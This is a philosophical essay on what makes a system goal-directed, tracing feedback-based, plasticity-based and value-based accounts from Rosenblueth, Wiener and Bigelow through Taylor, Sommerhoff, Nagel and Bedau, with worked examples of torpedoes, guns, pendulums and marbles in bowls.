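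It does not disappear entirely. If "intrinsic" means that the goal depends on how the torpedo works inside, then inputs and outputs are evidence about the goal but do not amount to having one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow sometimes went beyond inputs and outputs too. They based the concept of purpose on the awareness of voluntary activity, and an observer cannot see another person's awareness. They also wrote that a machine that predictively follows a light must have a structure adequate for interpreting what its photocell receives.

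The snake example raises a second tension. The paper states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal are needed at some time to direct it. A few lines later, it introduces a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas thinks the paper uses "feedback" in two ways, for the signal from the goal that starts every purposeful act and for the further signals along the way that only teleological behaviour responds to.

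This makes sense of the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes. But seeing the frog beforehand is not feedback as the paper defines it, because it does not correct anything the strike has done. There would be feedback over a longer stretch of behaviour, in which the snake misses, looks again and strikes in a new direction. Each strike would then be one step of the loop.

The machine that hits a lamp without detecting light is harder to defend as purposeful. It receives no signal from the lamp. The person who set it up saw the lamp and aimed the machine, as one would aim a gun. If the gun lacks an intrinsic goal because its user does the aiming, then so does this machine, and it is difficult to see why the paper lists it under purposeful behaviour. The paper's argument for intrinsic purpose applies only to systems with feedback.

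### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to most of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's definitions. He noted that if behaviour is any change with respect to surroundings, then a static object behaves whenever things move around it, as a lamp post would each time a car drove past. This is true, but it does little harm to the theory. The three had already conceded that "behaviour" covers too much by itself, and their first division classes the lamp post as passive because it supplies no energy.

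His complaint about the word "correlation" matters more, because the definition of a goal relies on that word. He observed that the authors used it once and never defined it, so he took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. On this reading, almost any final state could count as a goal. A stone in the grass, for example, lies at a definite distance from the nearest tree. Only the words "directed to" can then exclude the stone, and they are the words that most need explaining.

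Taylor also restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal. He suggested that negative feedback controls an object when the effects of the object's behaviour act back on it indirectly to oppose whatever it is doing. Air resistance nearly fits this description, because a moving object pushes the air and the air pushes back harder the faster the object goes, but air resistance does not return the object to a particular place. The original definition avoids this problem only because it refers to an error with respect to a goal, so it needs an independent way to say what the goal is.

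His best-known counterexample is a torpedo on a rope. A ship pulls in the torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose until it hits the hull. If a wave pushes the torpedo to one side, the rope corrects the disturbance by pulling it back into line. The torpedo ends up in the same position relative to the ship as a homing torpedo would, but hardly anybody would say that this torpedo was trying to hit the ship.

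Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in the October issue of the same journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, and they were plainly irritated. After listing his objections to their criteria for purpose and to their uses of "behaviour", "vague", "correlation" and "final condition", they remarked that he seemed to emphatically reject almost everything in the original paper. They treated some of his points as purely verbal and thought his picture of causes was too close to Newtonian physics to suit complex systems.

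They also offered their own example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a human driver, were steering it.

If the man dodges to the left, the car turns left, and if he runs back the other way, it turns round. This is a good example because someone on the pavement could predict these turns without knowing what was behind the windscreen, but would need to refer to the man's position to do so. The torpedo on the rope is different because the ship's winch provides the energy that moves it, whereas the homing torpedo uses its own motor and takes only a signal from the ship. The first division in the original classification therefore makes the torpedo on the rope passive,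 and so not purposeful.

But the reply gives up this defence. Nahas notes that the authors revised their classification in 1950 to include passive purposeful behaviour, with a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. A compass needle swings back to north after a push because the earth's magnetic field pulls it. If the needle is purposeful, the torpedo on the rope arguably is too, and the marble can no longer be excluded for being passive. The authors could still deny that these systems are *teleological*, since the systems lack signals that report an error. The theory would then depend entirely on the difference between a signal and a pull, and the 1943 paper does not define "signal".

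### Taylor's rejoinder

In a rejoinder in the same volume of the journal, Taylor accepted that the reply had clarified the authors' position and removed some of his difficulties. He also accepted their complaint that he had criticised their conception of purpose without offering his own, but he denied that this weakened his criticisms.

His own conception relied on belief and desire. Roughly, an agent behaves purposefully if it wants something and acts as it does because it believes this will help to bring it about. He used both words broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say that the man believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. This conception also covers people who look for things that are not there, because people can want and believe in things that don't exist. And it explains how people know their own purposes without, as he pointed out, having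 to watch what they do.

That last point is correct, but it is not an objection to the car example, because it concerns how the driver knows the goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener were asking whether the car would behave any differently on the road without a driver. The broad sense of "belief" may also cover more than he intended. If someone can believe that a chair is strong without thinking about it, an account of tacit belief has to explain why a torpedo does not tacitly believe that the ship is to its left.

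Taylor also questioned whether the theory was new and whether "purpose" was the right word for its subject. In 1917 Ralph Barton Perry, a philosopher Wiener knew from his student days at Harvard, had reviewed a thesis that Taylor considered virtually identical, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. In 1914 Stevenson Smith had described many cases of this kind of regulation as "auto-adjustment", without mentioning purpose. Whether the thesis was new has no bearing on whether it is true. Smith's vocabulary is a more serious challenge, because it suggests that one could describe everything the torpedo does without saying that it has a goal.

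The reply does least to answer Taylor's objection about how to identify the goal. In his first paper, Taylor had argued that it is hard to pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. In the rejoinder he added, crediting an earlier paper by C. A. Mace, that one can plausibly call any state that actually results the end. Hans Jonas and other philosophers later made the related complaint that the theory leaves out the agent who is supposed to have the goal.

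The loop partly answers this objection. Its goal is the state at which the correction is zero, and the process need not end there. When *k* is 2.2, the machine moves further from its goal with each step, but every correction still points towards it, so an observer could identify the goal from the corrections even though the machine never reaches it. This criterion rules out most of the states that Mace's argument would allow, including the patch of open water where a torpedo runs out of fuel.

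Suppose a fitter mistakenly mounts the torpedo's sensor at a slight angle, so the torpedo steers for a point ten metres behind the ship. The correction is zero at that point, so judging by the loop alone, the torpedo is aiming for the water behind the ship and getting there. We can say that it is aiming for the ship and missing only if we know what its builders wanted.

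## Plasticity and persistence: defining goals by what a system would do

Defining a goal by a feedback loop works only for systems that measure an error, and an observer may not know whether a system does that. Several philosophers and biologists instead defined goals by the behaviour that the loop produces. On their accounts, a system has a goal if it would still reach the same end from other starting points or despite obstacles, whatever the mechanism.

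### Filings, lovers and frogs

In 1890 the psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology*, compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. With nothing in the way, both move in a straight line. If a card covers the poles of the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, although they could get closer to the magnet by going a short way round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. The filings follow a fixed path, and whether they reach the magnet depends on what happens to be in the way. With Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

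He drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Both rise through a pail of water, the frog because it needs to breathe. If someone inverts a jar full of water over them, the bubbles collect under its base, while the frog swims back down, finds the rim and comes up outside.

The frog and Romeo both have to move away from what they want before they can reach it. Suppose Juliet is 3 metres from Romeo, directly across a wall that ends 4 metres to his left. When he gets to the end of the wall, he is 5 metres from her. A machine that made only moves that reduced its distance from her would stay pressed against the wall, like one of James's iron filings. A simple homing torpedo would presumably get stuck behind a breakwater in much the same way, although it can correct its course after a wave pushes it aside. Whether it passes James's test therefore depends on what is in its way.

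James took the choice of means as the mark of a mind. Physiologists had already tried this test on frogs with little or no brain. If acid irritates a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery would not behave like this, since the right trigger of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James noted that sometimes the stump only moved through the air, and he reported their argument without judging it. Unless we credit a spinal cord with a mind, the frog's change of foot seems better evidence of a goal than of a mind.

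### Half the cells, a whole larva

The embryologist Hans Driesch found something similar in organisms that did not yet have nerves. His opponent Wilhelm Roux thought of the early embryo as a mosaic in which each cell already had a fixed future. Roux had killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell had grown into half an embryo.

In 1891 and 1892 Driesch took sea-urchin embryos at the two-cell stage and shook them until the cells separated. If Roux was right, each cell should have formed half a larva. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia reports that single cells instead developed into whole embryos and then into complete but smaller larvae. Roux replied that cells must be able to heal an injury such as the shaking. This may have saved his theory of normal development, but it is compatible with describing the embryo as directed towards a whole larva,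 because healing is one way of reaching the usual end after a disturbance.

Frogs seemed to be an exception until 1910, when Jesse Francis McClendon got Driesch's result with frog embryos. The important difference was that Driesch had separated living cells, whereas Roux had left a dead cell attached to the living one, and the dead cell held back the living one's growth. A frog embryo can therefore make up for the loss of half its cells if they are removed, but not if they are left dead and attached.

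Driesch also pressed embryos between plates, which changed the planes along which the cells divided. This moved nuclei into unusual parts of the embryo, for example from the future gut lining to the future outer layer. The larvae were still normal, according to Oxford University Press' *Further Development 2.2*. Driesch concluded that a cell's position within the whole probably helps determine what it becomes. That would explain both experiments without requiring any cell to represent the finished larva, although Driesch later believed that a non-physical agency guided development.

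In *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (1945), the marine biologist E. S. Russell saw the same directedness in development, physiology and behaviour. A definition that fits all three can't depend on brains or any other particular mechanism.

### Braithwaite's range of circumstances

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite offered such a definition in 1947. He used *variancy* for the range of circumstances in which a system would reach a given end, including different starting points and different events along the way. Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to that end if the range is wide. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) builds on Braithwaite and describes behaviour as plastic if moderate changes to the starting state make virtually no difference to the outcome. Kodaj's example is a rat in a maze with food at the centre. If the rat can smell the food and there is a way through from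 every entrance, the rat reaches the food from all of them.

Only a very narrow range of throws would land a stone on a particular patch of grass, but if we describe the end as "the ground", the range includes almost every throw. To rule out the ground as a goal too, we need an obstacle like James's card. If a table is in the way, the stone comes to rest on it and does not move to the edge. Kodaj says much the same about a waterfall. If someone diverts the river upstream, it does not curve back to the same cliff, and if someone builds a dam at the cliff, the water does not flow around it to the pool.

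The torpedo's range is much wider. Suppose a homing torpedo and an unguided one both travel at 20 metres per second towards a ship 100 metres long that will cross their path 2,000 metres away, so they take 100 seconds to get there. The crew aims the unguided torpedo at the point where the middle of the ship will be if the ship keeps to 10 metres per second. It hits only if the ship is within 50 metres of the expected position, so the ship's average speed must be between 9.5 and 10.5 metres per second. The homing torpedo can also hit a ship that slows to 5 metres per second, stops or turns round, as long as it can still detect the ship and has enough fuel.

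Even the unguided torpedo reaches the ship in more than one circumstance, so plasticity comes in degrees. Braithwaite's range by itself gives no reason to draw a line at any particular width. The two torpedoes also differ in that the homing one changes its movement when the ship does.

### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff built this difference into a definition in his 1950 book *Analytical Biology*. He called the relation he had in mind *directive correlation*. Let *a* be what the system does at a certain time and *e* the state of its environment at that time. The goal, if it comes about, comes about later. The action is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to that goal, when all of the following are true:

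- The system reaches the goal only if a and e match in a particular way, which we can write as f(a, e) = 0.
- Some earlier variable *c* is a cause of both a and e. Over a certain range of values of c, both of them change when c changes, and they do so in such a way that f(a, e) is still 0.
- a and e could have varied independently. Apart from the influence of c, any value of a in the range could have occurred together with any value of e.

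Sommerhoff's name for c was the *coenetic* variable, from a Greek word for "common".

For a gun that tracks a target, e is the target's bearing (its compass direction from the gun) at the moment of firing, and a is the bearing of the barrel. If the shell is so fast that the target's movement during its flight is negligible, the shell hits only if a = e, so f(a, e) = a − e. The common cause c is the target's position a moment earlier, which affects where the target is at firing and, through a gunner's eyes or a radar set, where the barrel points. The table compares this gun with one bolted down at 20°.

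| Target's bearing (e) | Tracking gun (a) | a − e | Bolted gun (a) | a − e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 10° | 0° | 20° | 10° |
| 20° | 20° | 0° | 20° | 0° |
| 30° | 30° | 0° | 20° | −10° |

An observer who watches only the shot at 20° sees both guns hit their target. The bolted gun satisfies f(a, e) = 0 then, but its bearing does not depend on c, so there is no directive correlation.

The requirement of independence rules out matches that could not have failed. The tracking gun turns on a pivot, so its barrel could point to 10° when the target is at 30°. With three possible bearings for each, there are nine combinations, and the gun produces only the three that give a hit. On a seesaw, by contrast, one end is always as far above the pivot as the other is below it, because the plank is rigid. If the heights of the two ends relative to the pivot are a and e, then a + e = 0 however the seesaw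 moves. It would be strange to say that one end goes up in order to match the other.

The matching condition need not be equality. Suppose the target's bearing increases by 2° every second and the shell takes 1.5 seconds to arrive. The gun has to aim 3° ahead, so f(a, e) = a − e − 3, and for targets at 10°, 20° and 30° it must point to 13°, 23° and 33°. The common cause has to include the target's speed as well as its position. Wiener and Bigelow were trying to solve this kind of problem for anti-aircraft guns.

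Sommerhoff's definition does not require feedback. The gun can satisfy it with a single shot, even if it receives no information about where the shell went. The definition also covers the snake, which Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to call purposeful although it strikes without feedback. The frog's position just before the strike is a cause of both the strike's direction and the frog's position when the snake arrives, so the two are directively correlated. Rosenblueth and colleagues' machine, which hits a lamp without being able to detect light, satisfies the definition only together with the operator who aims it.

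W. Ross Ashby, whose displacement test for equilibrium the marble passed, worked on directive correlation in his notebooks between 1958 and 1963. The index in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* lists attempts to express it in set theory and in matrices, and a page from 1961 on how to get to it from simple equilibrium. Another entry from that year is about how people often forget that planning must have a goal. Directive correlation must have one too, since we can't write down f until we have picked a candidate for the goal, G. We can pick the wrong candidate. If we guess that the gun's goal is to land its shells 10° to the right of the target, then f(a, e) = a − e − 10, and the tracking gun in the table never satisfies it.

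### Nagel and the water in the blood

Nagel thought that having a goal was a property of a whole system and of how its parts work together. He preferred this view to Mayr's, which relied on a program. He required both plasticity and persistence, and Bedau gives Nagel's definitions in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust its behaviour to internal or external events that threaten to prevent that state. Nagel also required the variables involved to be independent, much as Sommerhoff did.

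Plasticity and persistence often occur together, but a system can have one without the other. A rat might have memorised one route from each entrance of the maze and give up if a passage is blocked. Its behaviour is plastic with respect to the food but not persistent. Kodaj, who requires both, also imagines a rat that finds the food from only one entrance and scratches its ear if it starts anywhere else. He denies that this rat is directed at feeding.

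Nagel's standard example is the proportion of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks, the proportion starts to rise, so the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly. If the animal sweats, both rates change the other way. Bedau explains that accounts of this kind allow a system to oscillate around its goal or approach it without quite reaching it, so the proportion need not be exactly 90% at every moment.

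These invented rates, in arbitrary units, show how the two organs can share the work. The water level holds steady when the last column is zero.

| The animal is | Gain from outside | Release by muscles | Removal by kidneys | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resting | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| drinking | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| sweating | −4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

If the muscles always released 5 units of water, the kidneys could still balance the flows by removing 9 during drinking and 1 during sweating. The same state can therefore come about in different ways, as plasticity requires. But if the animal sweated out 8 units, the kidneys would have to add 3, which they can't do. If the muscles released 9 units instead, the kidneys could balance the flows by removing 1. A second organ that can adjust its flow widens the range of disturbances the system can withstand.

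This is why Nagel attributes the goal to the system. Neither the kidneys nor the muscles keep the blood at 90% water on their own, and each responds only to the amount of water in the blood. Even together, they have limits. An animal that finds no water for long enough will die, but that does not show that its kidneys and muscles were never regulating its blood.

### What a record leaves out

An observer could record everything a system has done and still not know whether it has a goal. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a car that makes a single trip. That trip doesn't show that the car is self-driving. The observer would have to see it reach its destination from arbitrary starting points and in varying traffic.

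More trips help, but even a long record can mislead. Three guns could be bolted in place at 10°, 20° and 30°, each with a target that happens to be in front of it. Their three hits would look the same as the tracking gun's three hits. If the first target had been at 30°, the gun bolted at 10° would have missed it and the tracking gun would have hit it, but a record of actual shots does not include that one. To tell the two cases apart, one can either move the target and fire again, or inspect the gun to see whether it is bolted in place or has a pivot and a radar set.

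Records can also leave out the behaviour that matters. The apparatus in behaviourist laboratories counted how often an animal pressed a lever. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* points out that it did not record how the animal reached the lever or whether it used different paws on different occasions. The count is the same whether the animal repeats one fixed movement or does whatever will get the lever down, but only an animal doing the latter would switch paws if one were sore.

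Definitions in terms of what would happen also allow a system to have a goal it fails to reach. If a separated sea-urchin cell dies because the water in the dish is too warm, it can still be true that the cell would have become a larva in cooler water.

Samengo measures how much a process narrows down its possible states. If a car is equally likely to start in any of eight places and always finishes in the same one, the uncertainty about its position falls by log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Samengo holds that one can ascribe a goal to any process that reduces uncertainty (or entropy) in this way. This is a useful measure of plasticity, but it doesn't depend on how the car gets there, so an unattended car that rolls into the same ditch from any of eight equally likely hillsides also scores 3 bits.

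### Which circumstances to include

A claim that a system would reach its end in other circumstances is informative only if it states the starting points and disturbances it covers, how long the system has, and how close to the end it must get. The rat would not reach the food in every circumstance, because somebody could seal off the centre of the maze. Saying that it would reach the food in some other circumstances is true, but the same is true of a bullet and its target. For the homing torpedo, the claim might cover any course that a ship can take within 2,000 metres, in open water, during the ten minutes that the fuel lasts. Somebody could test that claim, and would probably find it false if the listed disturbances included a breakwater.

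The philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that one can make almost any behaviour look plastic by describing its starting points finely enough. Kodaj illustrates this with a defective rat that can find the food from only one starting state. If we move a single molecule, we get another starting state from which the rat finds the food, and we can repeat this to get as many as we like. Kodaj replies that we should describe the start, the route and the end at the same level of detail. This at least prevents us from describing the start in molecules and the end in centimetres.

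Sommerhoff's condition suggests a better reply. Moving one molecule doesn't change what the rat has to do to reach the food, so it gives the rat no opportunity to adapt. Moving the rat to another entrance does give it one, because the old sequence of turns now leads somewhere else. We should count circumstances as different only when they call for different behaviour. By this standard the unguided torpedo has one circumstance, not a continuous range, since it does the same thing whether the ship travels at 9.5 or 10.5 metres per second.

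Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty in 1959. If one event always accompanies another, then behaviour that is plastic and persistent with respect to one is also plastic and persistent with respect to the other. If the rat always defecates after it eats, defecating would also count as its goal under this definition. Kodaj answers that an experimenter can separate the two by preventing the rat from defecating and watching whether it still goes for the food. Wright's artificial lamps separate light from oxygen for the plankton in the same way.

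Some accompaniments cannot be removed. The rat's heart beats whenever it eats, and the food always exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the rat. Kodaj would ignore such background conditions because they hold in every situation the rat could survive. He admits that the precise solution is far from obvious, but points out that other dispositions have the same problem. When a fragile glass breaks, its pieces also exert a slight gravitational pull on one another, but nobody concludes that fragility is a disposition to produce that pull.

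## The marble in the bowl: why returning to a state may not be enough

A marble in a bowl is plastic and persistent with respect to the bottom, much as a rat in a maze can be with respect to food. The same is true of a pendulum with friction, which ends up hanging straight down after any gust of wind. Yet hardly anybody thinks a marble or a pendulum has a goal. Bedau calls the task of finding a condition that excludes such systems the *equilibrium problem*.

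Nagel himself admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium is plastic and persistent. He couldn't solve this problem by excluding all equilibrium systems, because his standard example, the regulation of water in a mammal's blood, is one of them.

Even a strict definition of persistence is not enough to exclude systems like the marble in the bowl. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, requires the system to make "compensatory changes" when something disturbs it. The bowl does not change when somebody pushes the marble, but the force on the marble does, from nothing at the bottom to a pull back towards it. Requiring some other part of the system to change too would exclude the bowl, but not a marble held between two springs, which change length whenever the marble moves.

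Another response is that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it returns to. Bedau gives three reasons to reject this. On this view, there would have been no goals before there were people, and forms of life that nobody ever discovers would have none. Someone could also care a great deal about whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

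### A cup of coffee that corrects its error

A cup of hot coffee seems to fit Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of teleological behaviour as control by error. According to Newton's law of cooling, which is roughly true of coffee, its temperature *T* changes at a rate proportional to the difference between *T* and the temperature of the room, *R*:

dT/dt = −k(T − R)

A machine that continuously measures its error, T − R, and corrects it at a rate proportional to the error obeys the same equation. If *k* is 0.07 per minute, the error halves about every ten minutes. Coffee that starts at 80°C in a room at 20°C cools to about 50°C after ten minutes, 35°C after twenty and 27.5°C after thirty. If somebody then reheats it to 60°C, it cools to about 40°C in ten minutes and 30°C in twenty.

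The coffee is a harder case than the marble in one respect. The difference between the coffee's temperature and the room's drives heat out of the coffee. A slope pushes the marble back, and one could object that a slope is not a difference between two states.

The coffee's temperature even tracks a changing room temperature. If the room warms by 0.1 degrees per minute, the coffee eventually warms at the same rate and stays about 1.4 degrees behind. This lag is *v*/*k*, the same formula as for a machine that follows a goal moving at speed *v*. Unlike some error-correcting machines, the coffee never overshoots, but a pendulum does, and it is no more purposeful than the coffee.

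We therefore can't tell from the equation whether a system has a goal. The mathematics is the same whether *R* is a number someone has set on the machine's dial or the temperature of the air around the coffee.

### Nagel's condition and the Watt governor

Nagel thought that marbles and pendulums were too simple to have goals. He added a condition that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

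A simple pendulum seems to fail this condition. Gravity pulls a one-kilogram bob back along its arc with a force of 1.7 newtons at 10° from the vertical and 3.4 newtons at 20°. The force can't be 3.4 newtons when the bob is at 10°, because the laws of mechanics determine the restoring force from the bob's distance from its resting place.

Nagel contrasted this with a steam engine that has a Watt governor. The engine turns an upright spindle through a belt or gears. The governor's two balls hang on arms from the top of the spindle. When the balls swing outwards, the arms slide a collar along the spindle, and the collar moves a lever that partly closes the valve in the steam pipe.

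If we ignore friction and the weight of the arms and lever, the balls settle at a vertical distance below the top of the spindle of

h = g/ω²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *ω* is the spindle's speed in radians per second. At 60 turns per minute, *h* is about 25 centimetres, and at 66 turns it is about 20.5. A 10% increase in speed therefore lifts the balls by more than 4 centimetres, which the lever can turn into a useful movement of the valve.

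This formula relates the balls to the speed of the spindle, not the engine. If someone takes off the belt, the laws of nature allow any combination of engine speed and arm angle. Nagel's defence of his condition, which Bedau quotes, relies on this. The engine's speed and the angle of the arms depend on each other only because of how somebody has connected the parts. Nagel accepted that if the relation between them were a law of nature, the engine and governor would not be a goal-directed system.

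The condition makes goals depend on what people know. Suppes notes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel required only that no *known* law connect the variables, and that Nagel was content with this relativity. *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (Babcock, 2023) quotes a passage in which Nagel wrote that a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton. But pendulums swung the same way before Newton as after, so it would be better to require that no actual law, discovered or not, connects the variables. People could then be wrong about whether a system has a goal, but their discoveries would not change whether it has one.

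### Which variables have to be independent?

Nagel's condition does not specify which variables it covers. Bedau considers six ways to make it precise and argues that each either includes a system without a goal or excludes a system that has one.

The simplest version of the condition requires that at least two independent variables, of any kind, govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. It also admits a pendulum hanging from a rising balloon, because gravity weakens with height. The change is only about 0.03% per kilometre, but the condition sets no minimum for how much a variable has to matter. Bedau adds that most real pendulums satisfy the condition, since factors such as air resistance vary independently of gravity. A marble made of something that melts satisfies it too. These are good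 counterexamples, because an unpredictable change in length, for example, does nothing to bring the bob back.

A defender can reply that only variables that help restore the state should count, and that there must be at least two. The kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood meet this requirement, while the rubber and balloon pendulums have only gravity. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so that gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Rejecting these two forces as not independent, because the bob's position determines both, would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, since the amount of water in the blood determines the rates of both. The requirement also seems too strict, because it would exclude the Watt governor, which restores the engine's speed only by changing the flow of steam.

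Requiring the two restoring variables to be coordinated as well as independent would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because neither gravity nor magnetism responds to the other. But it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, at least as Nagel described them, because each responds only to the water in the blood and not to the other. A physiologist might find some coordination that Nagel's simplified description leaves out. The kidneys and muscles would then meet the requirement, but the governor still would not, because it has no second restoring variable to coordinate with the steam.

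The next version requires the variables that disturb the system to be independent of those that restore it. As Woodfield had already pointed out, this excludes most systems that do have goals. If the amount of water an animal's kidneys removed did not depend on how much it drank, nothing would be regulating its blood. Persistence is the tendency of restoring forces to balance disturbing ones, so no persistent system could meet this condition.

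Bedau thinks this version at least excludes pendulums, but whether it does depends on when we look. A gust of wind can have any strength at the moment it hits the bob, whatever the bob's angle. The wind's force and the restoring force balance only if the wind keeps blowing and the bob settles at a new angle. Likewise, the load on a steam engine can drop suddenly while the governor's balls are still at their old height. Both systems meet the condition at the moment of the disturbance and fail it once they have settled. This supports Bedau's conclusion that the condition fails to separate the pendulum from the governed engine, though not quite for his reason.

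In response to Woodfield, Nagel still required the disturbing and restoring variables to be independent, but he made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the disconnected governor. Bedau replies that one can take a bowl apart too. If someone slices off its sides, nothing pushes a displaced marble back, so the balance between the forces came partly from the shape of the bowl.

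A defender could point out that after somebody disconnects the governor, the arms can still have any spread at any engine speed, whereas on what is left of the bowl the sideways force is zero wherever the marble is. But Bedau can repair his example by putting the marble on a board that someone can tilt. The marble can then be 5 centimetres from the centre with any of a wide range of forces acting on it. The laws of mechanics require a marble 5 centimetres from the centre to roll back only if it is in a bowl of a certain shape, just as they connect the engine's speed to the spread of the arms only when there is a belt.

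The last version, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between the disturbing and restoring variables not be "simple and direct". Bedau replies with an absurdly complicated pendulum. A steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and the whole pendulum hangs from the bob of a second one. The apparatus is in a gravity-free chamber, and a generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet. The temperature in the chamber depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. Bedau holds that no amount of added complication would give the pendulum a goal.

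This is probably the weakest of his counterexamples. The condition concerns the route from the disturbance to the correction, and most of the complexity here lies outside that route. The traffic changes the length of the rubber band, but the position of the bob has no effect on the traffic, and the correction still comes from just a magnet pulling on steel. If we made the route complex by adding a camera that measures how far the bob has moved and a circuit that sets the strength of the magnet accordingly, it would be much less obvious that the pendulum has no goal. A defender could therefore accept that complexity alone is not enough but hold that the right kind of connection is enough.

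Bedau concludes that how a system works internally does not determine whether it has a goal. The failure of six conditions does not prove this, although he refers to a general argument he makes elsewhere against every condition of this sort. He also believes that accounts based on internal mechanisms such as feedback have similar problems, but the six conditions he examines here all concern variables and the connections between them.

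### Does it matter where the energy comes from?

In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues would have excluded the marble for a different reason: it is passive. A finger that lifts a 5-gram marble 3 centimetres up the side of a bowl does about 1.5 millijoules of work, and this is all the energy the marble has for rolling back.

If somebody holds the marble against the side of the bowl for an hour before letting go, it isn't clear why the energy used to lift it shouldn't count as stored, like the energy in a clock's spring. But we can set this aside and ask whether a system that returns to equilibrium under its own power has a goal.

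Bedau's electromagnet suggests a test. If a battery keeps the magnet on at a constant current, whoever pushes the bob away works against the magnet's pull, and the magnet gives the bob only that much energy on its way back, so a defender could say that the push still supplies the energy. But suppose someone switches the magnet off, moves the bob aside and switches the magnet on again. In a chamber without gravity, moving the bob takes almost no work, so nearly all the energy for its return comes from the battery. If the battery is part of the system, the system is active. Yet it would be odd to say that switching the magnet off for a moment gave the pendulum a goal.

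Ashby's burning petrol is an example of the same point without any apparatus, since it uses its own energy to recover from a disturbance. Requiring active behaviour also excludes too much. A soaring vulture is passive by the 1943 standard, but if it is circling on rising air to look for a carcass, it surely has a goal.

### Goals that are good for something

Bedau proposes that marbles and pendulums lack goals because their return to equilibrium need not benefit anything. By contrast, a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and an engine's governor benefits the engine's users.

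He supports this with an imaginary animal that has a marble and a bowl as its organ of balance. The animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The marble obeys the same laws as any other marble in a bowl, but its movements are good for the animal. Bedau thinks this gives the marble a function and makes it part of a goal-directed system. He says the same about a marble in a bowl that people place on a surface to measure how stable the surface is.

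Someone could object that the larger system makes the difference here, not the value. Bedau answers that a complicated solar system may contain an equilibrium system, and neither need have a goal. This shows that being part of something complicated is not enough, but being part of the right kind of mechanism might be. For the organ to be useful, the animal must presumably sense where the marble is and adjust its posture, which is a way of correcting an error. The example therefore adds both a benefit and a feedback loop.

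To separate benefit from feedback, imagine that the bowl holds rainwater and has a small hole in the bottom. The marble plugs the hole whenever it rolls back, so the birds in the garden have water to drink. The marble's return now has a benefit without any feedback, but few people would say that the marble has acquired a goal. Value therefore cannot account for the whole difference between the marble and the torpedo. This is consistent with Bedau's view, which is only that value is necessary for a goal, not sufficient.

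Bedau's account also depends on a theory of value that he does not provide. By "good for" he means roughly that something promotes a thing's own interests, whatever anyone else wants from that thing. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water to keep going, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the whirlpool. He admits that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools don't would take a theory of value. Without one, the account is hard to apply to an unfamiliar system that may or may not have interests.

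Another worry is that science describes a world without values, and therefore without goals. Bedau replies that his account only links goals to value, so goals are real if value is real and projected onto nature if value is projected. He adds that whether a plant is healthy seems to be something botanists can find out, unlike whether an act is just. Some philosophers explain what is good for a thing by its natural end, and combining that view with Bedau's risks circularity. He points out that nobody has to combine them, and he thinks the two could still be informative together.

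More serious trouble comes from systems that pursue something of no benefit to anyone. A cat may crouch for hours at a mousehole with no mouse behind it, an example that Tugby takes from Israel Scheffler. This case is easy to handle, because catching a mouse would be good for the cat even if waiting at this hole is not. Bedau also allows for mistakes by people, saying in a note that a system need not be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be.

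That exception does not cover every case. According to Tugby, Rosenblueth and Wiener observed in 1950 that someone could design a weapon that, against their intentions, sought out and killed innocent people. The designer intended the weapon to be valuable, but not for this. The weapon is aiming at enemies and missing them if its goal depends on what the designer intended, but it is aiming at its victims if its goal depends on what it does when they run away. The second interpretation is more useful to people trying to escape the weapon.

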